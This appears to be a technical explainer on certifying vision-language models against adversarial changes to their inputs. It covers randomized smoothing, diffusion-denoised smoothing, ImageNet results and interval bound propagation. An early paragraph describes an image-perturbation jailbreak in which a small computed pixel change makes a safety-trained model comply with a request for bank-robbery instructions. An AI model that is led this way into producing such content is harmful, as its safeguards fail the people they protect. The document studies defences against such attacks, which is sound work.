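# Certified robustness for vision-language models: what randomized smoothing and interval bound propagation can and cannot guarantee

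## What does a robustness certificate promise, and how do vision-language models work?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated size can change a neural network's answer. Researchers developed such proofs mainly for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Two well-known methods are randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of the network's answers on many noisy copies of the input, and interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every value inside the network. Vision-language models are harder to certify because they take text as well as an image and often reply in free text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) defines such a model as a function from an image and a text to an output, which may be a sentence, a class label or a score.

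An attack by Qi and colleagues, described in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025), shows why a proof is needed. They collected requests that a safety-trained model should refuse, such as one for step-by-step instructions for robbing a bank. When the request comes with an ordinary picture, the model refuses. The attacker then makes a small, specially computed change to the picture's pixels and sends the same words again. This time the model complies. The picture need not be related to the request. Attacks usually come through images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve image or video inputs.

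A developer can respond by training the model on attacked images and then checking that the known attacks no longer work. In *SoK*, their survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) recount that many defences of this kind passed their first tests but failed once attackers adapted to them. Surviving every known attack is evidence only about those attacks, whereas a certificate covers every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tried. A certificate therefore gives a lower bound on the model's robustness, while a successful attack gives an upper bound.

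### What a certificate covers

Every certificate holds relative to a threat model, the set of changes open to the attacker. In the standard version that Li and colleagues set out, the attacker knows the network completely, parameters included, and may replace the input $x_0$ with any $x$ from the region

$$B_{p,\epsilon}(x_0)=\{x:\ \|x-x_0\|_p<\epsilon\}.$$

The number $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ fixes how to measure it. For a change $\delta$ with entries $\delta_i$, one entry per colour value, the two norms that recur in this field are

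$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

A radius of 0.5 means little unless the norm is also given, because the L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels consists of 338,688 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 1/255, one brightness step in a common image file, gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.004 but an L2 norm of about 2.3. Changing just one number from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms, so this change is larger than the first in L-infinity but smaller in L2.

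A certificate covers only changes within its threat model. A proof about small pixel changes does not cover a rotated picture or a reworded prompt. For models with several inputs, Jain and colleagues define the threat model with a separate limit $\epsilon_i$ for each input. Seferis and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and let only the image vary.

To prove that a classifier's answer $y_0$ is safe, one looks for the worst case. The network $f$ gives each class a score and answers with the highest. For any rival class $y'$, the smallest lead that $y_0$ keeps over it anywhere in the region is

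$$\mathcal{M}(y_0,y')=\min_{x\in B_{p,\epsilon}(x_0)}\big(f(x)_{y_0}-f(x)_{y'}\big).$$

If this minimum lead is positive for every rival, no permitted change can alter the answer. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so in practice exact methods are limited to small networks. Scalable deterministic methods instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum. If the true minimum is 0.3 and the method computes a lower bound of 0.1, the input is certified. A cruder method that computes −0.1 has to report "not verified", even though the input is robust.

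Both versions of the method are sound, meaning that neither certifies an input at which a permitted attack exists. A sound method may still fail to certify a robust input, so a missing certificate can mean either that the model is fragile or that the bound is too loose. For large networks in particular, a tiny or absent certified region is weak evidence that the network is easy to attack.

Interval bound propagation gives deterministic certificates, which rule out error. Randomized smoothing relies on random samples, so its certificates are correct only with high probability. Seferis and colleagues set the permitted error rate at 0.001, so a vulnerable input has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being certified by mistake, and the expected number of wrong certificates over 1,000 inputs is at most one. This rate measures how often sampling can produce a wrong certificate, not how often attacks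 succeed. When a certificate is correct, no attack inside the certified region succeeds.

The certified radius at an input is the largest distance for which the certificate holds. The methods are conservative, so the true distance to the nearest input with a different answer may be much larger. For a whole test set, researchers report certified accuracy at a radius $R$, the share of inputs that the model answers correctly and with a certified radius of at least $R$. If a model labels eight of ten images correctly and five of those eight have a radius of 0.5 or more, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50%. The answer must be correct because a useless network that answers "dog" to every picture also has an unlimited radius everywhere.

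A successful certification run on a model with billions of parameters therefore shows little by itself beyond the fact that the method runs at that size. The radius may still be too small to cover the changes that real attackers make, and the certified "answer" may not be what a user cares about. Whether the certified answer is what the user cares about depends on how the model is built.

### One step of attention

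Almost all modern vision-language models use the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens and represents each one as a vector. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and usually a small square patch in an image. To turn a patch into a vector, the network flattens its pixels into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix.

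Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. Learned matrices turn the token vectors into queries, keys and values, and the whole computation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the individual queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For a single query $q$ with keys $k_1,\dots,k_m$ and values $v_1,\dots,v_m$ it goes as follows. The network takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which keeps the results from growing with the length of the vectors:

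$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{l}e^{s_l}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j w_j v_j.$$

If two keys have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are the numbers 10 and 0, the output is 8.8. If a change to the input brings both scores to 1, the weights become equal and the output drops to 5, although neither value has changed. In a real network the values usually change too, so the output contains products of quantities that an attacker can change at the same time, and interval methods give loose bounds on such products.

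A transformer runs several of these computations in parallel (eight in the original design), passes each token through a small feed-forward network, and repeats the whole block many times. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. Vaswani and colleagues also used a second kind of attention, in which the queries come from the translation in progress and the keys and values come from the source sentence. Replacing the source sentence with an image gives cross-modal attention, which mixes values computed from the image into the text representation, using weights that depend on both the image and the text.

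### Where image and text meet

The simplest design, the dual encoder, has no cross-modal attention. It uses one encoder to turn an image into a vector and another to do the same for text. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced it and reports training on 400 million image-text pairs. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart.

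 To classify a picture, the user writes out each candidate label $y_i$ as a sentence $p(y_i)$, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the label whose text vector points most nearly in the direction of the image vector. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives the rule as

$$\hat{y}=\underset{i}{\arg\max}\ \frac{f_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))}{\|f_{\text{img}}(x)\|\,\|f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))\|}.$$

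Image and text are combined only in this final dot product. Once the user has fixed the list of labels, the text vectors are constants that can be stored and reused, and the model is an image encoder followed by a linear classifier, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* points out. The output to certify is then a class label, so all the definitions above apply unchanged. The certificate holds only for that list and its exact wording, since adding or rewording a label could change the prediction.

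A dual encoder cannot generate text. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, gave this as a reason for instead connecting an image encoder to a language model through separate cross-attention layers. Flamingo, a family of models from DeepMind, reduces each image to 64 vectors and inserts the cross-attention layers between the language model's existing layers. There, the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. The image vectors never join the text sequence. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) explain in *CASA* that in designs of this type the image vectors also stay the same from layer to layer, while the text vectors take in information from them and pass it to later layers.

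Flamingo produces its reply one token at a time. With $x_{\leq\ell}$ for the images that precede token $y_\ell$, the probability of a whole reply is

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}p(y_\ell\mid y_{<\ell},\,x_{\leq \ell}).$$

A vision-language model outputs a string of text unless the user restricts its answer. For multiple-choice questions, Alayrac and colleagues compute the probability of each option and choose the most probable one, which turns the model into a classifier with a short list of labels.

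Most recent models follow a third design and place image tokens directly in the language model's own input sequence. Böhle and colleagues call this the dominant approach and describe cross-attention models as scarce. LLaVA, an openly available model that much of the certification work uses, is a clear example. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) sets out the original version: a CLIP image encoder $g$ turns the picture $X_v$ into features, and a learned matrix $W$ converts these into vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors,

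$$H_v=W\cdot g(X_v).$$

The language model then processes the image and words together. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). Patches 14 pixels wide give 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens per image.

This design combines text and images through ordinary self-attention in every layer of the language model, without a special layer for combining them. In each layer, a word's query is compared with the keys of both earlier words and image patches. A change to the image therefore passes through the image encoder, the connecting network, and every layer of the language model, and any method that tracks bounds step by step has to track them through all three networks.

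As with Flamingo, the output is free text, so we have to define what counts as an unchanged answer. Seferis and colleagues add an oracle, a second model that sorts the replies into a few classes, for instance harmful and harmless. They reject treating every distinct reply as its own class, which they consider useless for certification. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, there would be about $10^{450}$ classes, and "There is a cat on the sofa" would count as a different answer from "A cat is on the sofa". With the oracle, the certified statement for the bank-robbery request would be that the reply stays in the harmless class for every picture within the radius. The wording may still vary, and so may any facts in the reply that have no bearing on harm.

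## What does randomized smoothing guarantee for an image classifier?

An image classifier needs no oracle, because its output is already one label from a fixed list. Randomized smoothing starts from any such classifier $f$, the base model, and builds a second classifier $g$ on top of it, the smoothed model. To classify an image $x$, one adds random noise to all its colour values, runs $f$ on the noisy copy and repeats this many times. The answer of $g$ is the class that $f$ is most likely to return:

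$$g(x)=\underset{c}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The notation $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$ means that the noise added to each colour value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer chooses the noise level $\sigma$ once, for all images.

Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for this construction, and a second group had enlarged it, when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the votes alone can justify. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class among the noisy copies and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within L2 distance

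$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

of $x$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. It is 0 for a share of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about 2.33 for 0.99.

In practice researchers rarely estimate $p_B$. They assume the worst, that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, and set $p_B=1-p_A$. The formula then becomes

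$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, a 90% majority gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% majority gives 1.16. The simplified formula can give a much smaller radius than the full one when the votes are spread across many classes. If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 5%, the full formula gives 0.47 and the simplified one gives 0.13.

### Why a small shift cannot overturn the vote

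A tiny change to an image can change the output of $f$ arbitrarily. Seferis and colleagues explain that it cannot do this to $g$, because $g$ depends on a cloud of points around the image, and the clouds around the original and changed images mostly overlap. The proof makes this precise and is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B.

Suppose an attacker moves the image from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The noisy copies are now centred on $x+\delta$, but we know only that $f$ assigns class A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. To be safe, we have to assume that $f$ is the worst function consistent with this fact, the one that assigns class A to the smallest possible share of the noisy copies of $x+\delta$.

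That function can be built point by point. It has to label enough points A to make up a share $p_A$ of the old cloud, so it should use the points that weigh least in the new cloud compared with the old one. Rank all points $x'$ by the ratio of the new density to the old density, and label them A from the lowest ratio upwards until the share is full. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, guarantees that no other choice leaves A with a smaller share of the new cloud. For two Gaussian clouds with the same $\sigma$, the ratio works out as

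$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(x'-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This expression depends on $x'$ only through $\delta\cdot(x'-x)$, which measures how far $x'$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the attack. All points with the same ratio therefore lie on a plane perpendicular to $\delta$. The points with ratios below a cut-off form a half-space, the region on one side of such a plane. The worst base model is thus a linear classifier whose decision boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$.

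What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of $\delta$, the old cloud is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so a half-space that holds a share $p_A$ of it must end at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The new cloud has its centre at $\|\delta\|_2$. The share of it that still falls on the A side is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

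Class A keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, which holds exactly when $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, an attacker who moves the image by 0.4 can reduce the vote for A to 68% at worst. At 0.64, the worst case reaches 50% and the guarantee ends.

$R$ is the largest radius that can be proved without knowing more about $f$, because for any change longer than $R$, a half-space classifier can match the observed votes but give a different answer on the changed image. If $f$ is linear, $R$ equals the distance to the nearest image with a different answer, but it may be smaller than that distance for a neural network, whose decision boundary is curved.

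The proof uses only one property of $f$, its share of the votes. It assumes nothing about the number or type of layers or the values of the weights, and Cohen and colleagues even allow $f$ to be random. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise describes the bounds as depending on the vote share and the size of the change, regardless of the model's architecture. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, methods that follow bounds through a network layer by layer either assumed a particular kind of network or needed extensive adaptation for each new one, and nobody had made them work on full-size photographs. With smoothing, a larger network only makes each run slower. This is why researchers expected the method to scale, and why Seferis and colleagues chose it for vision-language models.

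The proof applies to any network because it uses only the network's votes, so knowing that a network is well behaved near $x$ does not increase the certified radius. A larger radius requires more noise or a clearer majority.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model $g$. An invisible change to the image may change the base model's answer at $x$ while the vote stays at 99%. An operator who certifies the smoothed model but deploys the base model therefore has no guarantee. For the certificate to apply, the operator must run the vote on every incoming image.

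Predicting a class by vote takes much less computation than certifying it. On ImageNet photographs with $\sigma=0.25$, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image for a vote over 100 noisy copies, and 65% of the answers were correct. Their prediction procedure abstains when the top class's lead could be due to chance. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention far more frequent by moving the image to a point just inside the certified radius, where the vote may be almost even. The certificate guarantees that the majority class stays the same there, but the prediction procedure can still abstain.

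### From the theorem to a computed radius

For a neural network, nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly, because that would require running the network on every possible noisy copy. The certification algorithm of Cohen and colleagues therefore estimates a lower bound on $p_A$ from samples. It first runs the base model on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and takes the most common class as its candidate A. It then draws a second, much larger batch of $n$ fresh copies, usually 100,000, and counts the number $k$ that the base model labels A.

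From $k$ and $n$ it computes the Clopper-Pearson lower bound, a standard confidence bound for a proportion. The bound is the value of $p$ at which a count of $k$ or more would have a probability of only $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give it in closed form as a quantile of the Beta distribution:

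$$\underline{p_A}=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(\alpha;\,k,\,n-k+1).$$

If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, the algorithm returns class A with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise it abstains. Suppose the classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as A, with $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$. The lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ is then about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.15, compared with 1.16 if the true share were known to be 99%.

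The algorithm needs one batch to choose the class and another to estimate its share of the votes, because the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the class was fixed before the count. If the same batch were used for both steps, the winning class's share would be overestimated on average. The simplified algorithm that Seferis and colleagues present does use a single batch, so the usual argument for the error rate does not cover it without modification.

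The finite number of votes also puts a ceiling on the radius. Imagine a perfect base model that labels every noisy copy A. The true $p_A$ is 1 and the true radius is infinite, but $n$ unanimous votes cannot distinguish a share of 1 from a share slightly below it. A share of $p$ produces $n$ unanimous votes with probability $p^n$, and setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the bound $\underline{p_A}=\alpha^{1/n}$. The largest radius that the algorithm can ever return is therefore

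$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$ the formula gives these values:

| Noisy copies $n$, all voting for A | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest certified radius (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9332 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the maximum radius than the one before, and a million copies would raise it to only about 2.17. In published results, this limit appears as a sudden drop in certified accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that an ImageNet classifier tested with $\sigma=0.5$ and 10,000 copies per image had a certified accuracy of 34.8% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. Accuracy fell to zero because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 1.60, not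 because the classifier suddenly became fragile.

Certification is slow for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for the 50,000 pictures in the validation set at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Certifying a model that writes text takes even longer, because each of those runs produces a whole reply. Lin and colleagues try to avoid most of the runs by replacing the network near $x$ with a linear approximation. They use the approximation to derive a distribution over the classes, then draw their samples from that distribution. They report stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing with close to a tenth of the computation. However, their confidence bound covers samples from the approximation, not the network's votes, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of the standard algorithm.

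A second complaint concerns the error rate. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a deterministic alternative, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where the guarantee must be absolute, and that a lower rate requires significantly more noisy copies. Whether a 0.1% chance is acceptable depends on the application. The claim about noisy copies looks overstated, at least for unanimous votes. With 100,000 copies, lowering $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius from 1.91 to about 1.82, and doubling the number of copies restores it in full. Cohen and colleagues also found that their certified accuracy was not very sensitive to $\alpha$.

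### Making the base model cope with noise

The theorem holds for every base model, but the radius is useful only if the base model labels the noisy copies correctly and consistently. The size of the noise makes this difficult. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and noise with $\sigma=0.5$ moves it by an L2 distance of about 194, roughly a hundred times the largest radius in the table above. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random noise "drowns out" the small adversarial change. But it also makes the images unlike any that a model trained only on clean photographs has had to classify. Lin and colleagues show that such a model's certified accuracy falls sharply as a result, both on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

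The older remedy is to train the base model on noisy images with the same $\sigma$ that the vote will use. Cohen and colleagues did this, which somewhat lowered ordinary accuracy. Their smoothed ImageNet models classified 67% of unattacked pictures correctly with $\sigma=0.25$, 57% with $\sigma=0.5$ and 44% with $\sigma=1$. More noise makes larger radii possible but destroys more of the picture. Training on noise also means that one can no longer simply add smoothing to a finished model, which matters when the model was expensive to train.

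Salman and colleagues proposed a way around retraining in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020). They left the classifier as it was and placed a denoiser in front of it, a separate network that removes the noise before the classifier runs:

$$f(x+\varepsilon)=f_{\text{clf}}\big(\text{denoise}(x+\varepsilon)\big).$$

The certificate needs no new proof because the theorem holds for any base model, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. The weak point was the quality of the denoiser. With one that Salman and colleagues trained for the purpose, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 33%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained network.

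Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, obtained a much better denoiser without training anything. They took a publicly available diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and used it only to clean up the noisy copies. One small conversion is necessary. A diffusion model learns from images of the form $\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$, with standard normal noise $\varepsilon$ and a factor $a_t$ that shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, whereas smoothing leaves the image at full strength and adds noise of size $\sigma$. The two agree if one picks the step at which

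$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}$$

and multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$.

An image generator would then run all the remaining denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues instead use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image in a single step, which saves hundreds of runs per noisy copy and is also more accurate. They suspect that each further step adds fresh noise and makes the denoiser fill in details that the classifier then has to interpret.

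A denoiser makes errors of its own. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the cleaned image as the original plus a multiple of the difference between the true noise $\varepsilon$ and the model's estimate $\tilde\varepsilon$. With the step chosen as above, the multiple is just $\sigma$:

$$\hat{x}=x+\sigma\,(\varepsilon-\tilde\varepsilon).$$

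The same error in estimating the noise therefore does more damage at higher noise levels. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and cleaned pictures grew steadily with $\sigma$, both in L2 norm and on a measure of perceived similarity. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned a classifier on noised and then denoised images. For each training image, Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that makes the cleaned picture especially misleading, then train the classifier on those pictures.

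### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The usual test is ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence known to work on it at full resolution. The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, at five L2 radii.

| System | Noisy copies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
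| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| Sun and colleagues (2025) | 10,000 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |

Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The guaranteed L-infinity radius is far smaller because it shrinks with the square root of the number of colour values.

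Cohen and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 500 images. Their 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 must come from the model with $\sigma=1$, although their summary table lists it under $\sigma=0.5$. At $\sigma=0.5$, 100,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 1.91, and Carlini and colleagues list the 19% with the 44% ordinary accuracy of the $\sigma=1$ model.

Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million and tested the combination on 1,000 images. At radius 0.5, their certified accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than the best earlier result. They achieved this without training any models themselves, although their components had been trained on more data than those of earlier systems. The advantage disappears at larger radii. At radius 3, their certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for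 the best purpose-trained model in their comparison.

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest recent figures, but they tested on only 100 images. A percentage measured on so few images is uncertain by about nine or ten points in either direction, so their lead over Carlini and colleagues' published 71.1% at radius 0.5 could be chance. A fairer comparison is with Hedayatnia and colleagues' own run of the fine-tuned version of the earlier method, which reached 68%, 59%, 49%, 39% and 22% at radii 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Their figures are six or seven points higher than these at radii 0.5, 1.5 and 3, five points higher at radius 1, and one point higher at radius 2. Training on misleading noise probably helps, but measuring how much would take a larger test.

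Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, drop the separate denoiser. They train a single vision transformer to produce similar internal vectors for a picture at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to name the class, so one run of one network handles both the noise and the classification. They report a gain of up to 11.6 points over Carlini and colleagues' method, but they compare against their own run of that method with a weaker classifier. That run reached only 41.4% at radius 1, while the original paper reports 54.3%. Compared with the published figures, Lei and colleagues' results are worse at radii 0.5 and 1 and better by two or three points at 1.5 and 2. The speed gain is much clearer. A smaller version of their model certifies an image in 6 seconds with 10,000 copies, while the diffusion method took 3 minutes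 and 52 seconds on the same type of GPU.

Most rows of the table also overstate what a single smoothed model can certify across radii, because researchers usually run several noise levels and print the best result for each radius. The 71.1% and 29.5% of Carlini and colleagues come from different smoothed models, but an operator has to pick one. Sun and colleagues ran the off-the-shelf diffusion system at two fixed noise levels. With $\sigma=0.5$ it certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2, and with $\sigma=1$ it certified 47.8% and 24.0% at the same radii.

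The best noise level differs from image to image, but choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image can break the proof. The theorem compares two noise distributions of the same width, and if the attacker's change to the image also changes $\sigma$, the vote at $x+\delta$ comes from a different smoothed model. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate holds if $\sigma$ stays constant throughout the certified region. They use a second network to choose between the two noise levels and smooth that network too, which certifies that its choice will not change nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error rates add up, so each network is certified with an error rate of 0.0005. With a classifier fine-tuned for it, this system certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. It keeps most of the low-noise model's accuracy at small radii but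 certifies fewer images at radius 2 than the high-noise model does.

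## What does interval bound propagation guarantee, and why has it stayed with small networks?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the whole set of permitted inputs rather than from samples. Under the L-infinity norm, this set is a list of intervals, one for each colour value. If no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$, each lies between its original value minus $\epsilon$ and its original value plus $\epsilon$. IBP uses these intervals to compute bounds for the first layer, then uses those bounds to compute bounds for the second layer, and so on up to the class scores.

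Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, do this with two matrix multiplications per layer. They describe each interval by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, which is half its width. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$; fully connected layers and convolutions both have this form. The new centre and radius are

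$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with all its minus signs removed. The signs do not matter for the radius because an attacker can raise one input and lower another. If a neuron computes $2x_1-3x_2$ and each input can move by 0.1, the result can move by $0.2+0.3=0.5$.

Between affine layers, most networks in this field apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Its output never falls when its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval $[l,u]$ gives the new bounds:

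$$l'=\max(0,l),\qquad u'=\max(0,u).$$

An interval from −1 to 3 becomes one from 0 to 3. After the last layer, the score of each class $y$ lies between $l_y$ and $u_y$, and IBP certifies the answer $y_0$ if

$$l_{y_0}>u_{y'}\quad\text{for every other class } y'.$$

The gap $l_{y_0}-u_{y'}$ is a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest lead that $y_0$ can have over $y'$.

Interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, whereas randomized smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image. The interval certificates are deterministic and apply to the network itself, so an operator can still run the network once per image.

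Interval bound propagation can cover text edits as well as pixel changes. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied it to sentences in which an attacker may replace a few characters or words. A box around all the resulting word vectors would also contain sentences with every word replaced, so they start from a tighter shape with one corner for each single replacement, stretched in proportion to the number of replacements allowed. They pass each corner through the first layer and continue with ordinary intervals. Their networks were shallow text classifiers, and they call scaling to large models an open challenge.

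### How the bounds become loose

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each known to within 0.1, and two neurons both compute $x_1-x_2$. Each neuron's value is then known to within 0.2. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts one of these values from the other, the result is always 0. But IBP gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4, because it subtracts two intervals of radius 0.2 that contain no information about how the values depend on each other.

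A lost dependency of this kind can stop IBP from certifying a robust prediction. Suppose two classes have scores $x_1-x_2+0.3$ and $x_1-x_2$, and both inputs range from −0.1 to 0.1. The first class always leads by 0.3, but IBP puts its score between 0.1 and 0.5 and the other between −0.2 and 0.2. These ranges overlap, so the check fails. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by subtracting one score's formula from the other's before computing bounds for the last layer, which gives exactly 0.3 in this example. This works only for the last layer, so losses in earlier layers remain.

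Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give a formula for the loss in networks that consist only of affine layers. If every input can move by $\epsilon$, the exact radius of the outputs and the radius that IBP computes are

$$r_{\text{exact}}=\big|W_L\cdots W_2W_1\big|\,\epsilon,\qquad r_{\text{IBP}}=|W_L|\cdots|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon.$$

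In the exact formula, positive and negative terms can cancel when the matrices are multiplied. IBP removes the minus signs first, so nothing cancels. For the two neurons above, the exact product is 0 and the IBP product is 0.4.

The same loss occurs when a layer only rotates its input. A box turned by 45 degrees no longer lines up with the axes, so IBP must enclose it in a new box whose sides are $\sqrt2$ times as long. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) uses this example, known as the wrapping effect, to explain why the bounds are especially loose in deep networks. Eight such rotations return every point to where it started, but the sides of the box are then 16 times as long.

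Mao and colleagues prove that for randomly initialised affine networks the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius shrinks polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take layers in which each neuron has 1,024 inputs and random, normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 1/32, which keeps ordinary values at about the same size from layer to layer. The average absolute weight is about 0.025, so one layer widens an interval by a factor of

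$$1024\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\times\tfrac{1}{32}\approx 25.5.$$

Four layers widen the interval by a factor of $25.5^4$, or about 425,000. A permitted change of 1/255 in each input would thus lead to bounds of roughly ±1,700 on scores whose typical size is 1 or less. The exact radius after four layers is only about 25 times the input radius, because the product of the four matrices has entries of about the same size as those of a single matrix. ReLU halves the width of an interval centred on 0, which slows the growth of the bounds, but they still grow exponentially.

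*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes IBP as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods and notes that its bounds often become vacuous on deep networks. Vacuous bounds are still correct, but they are too loose to certify robustness.

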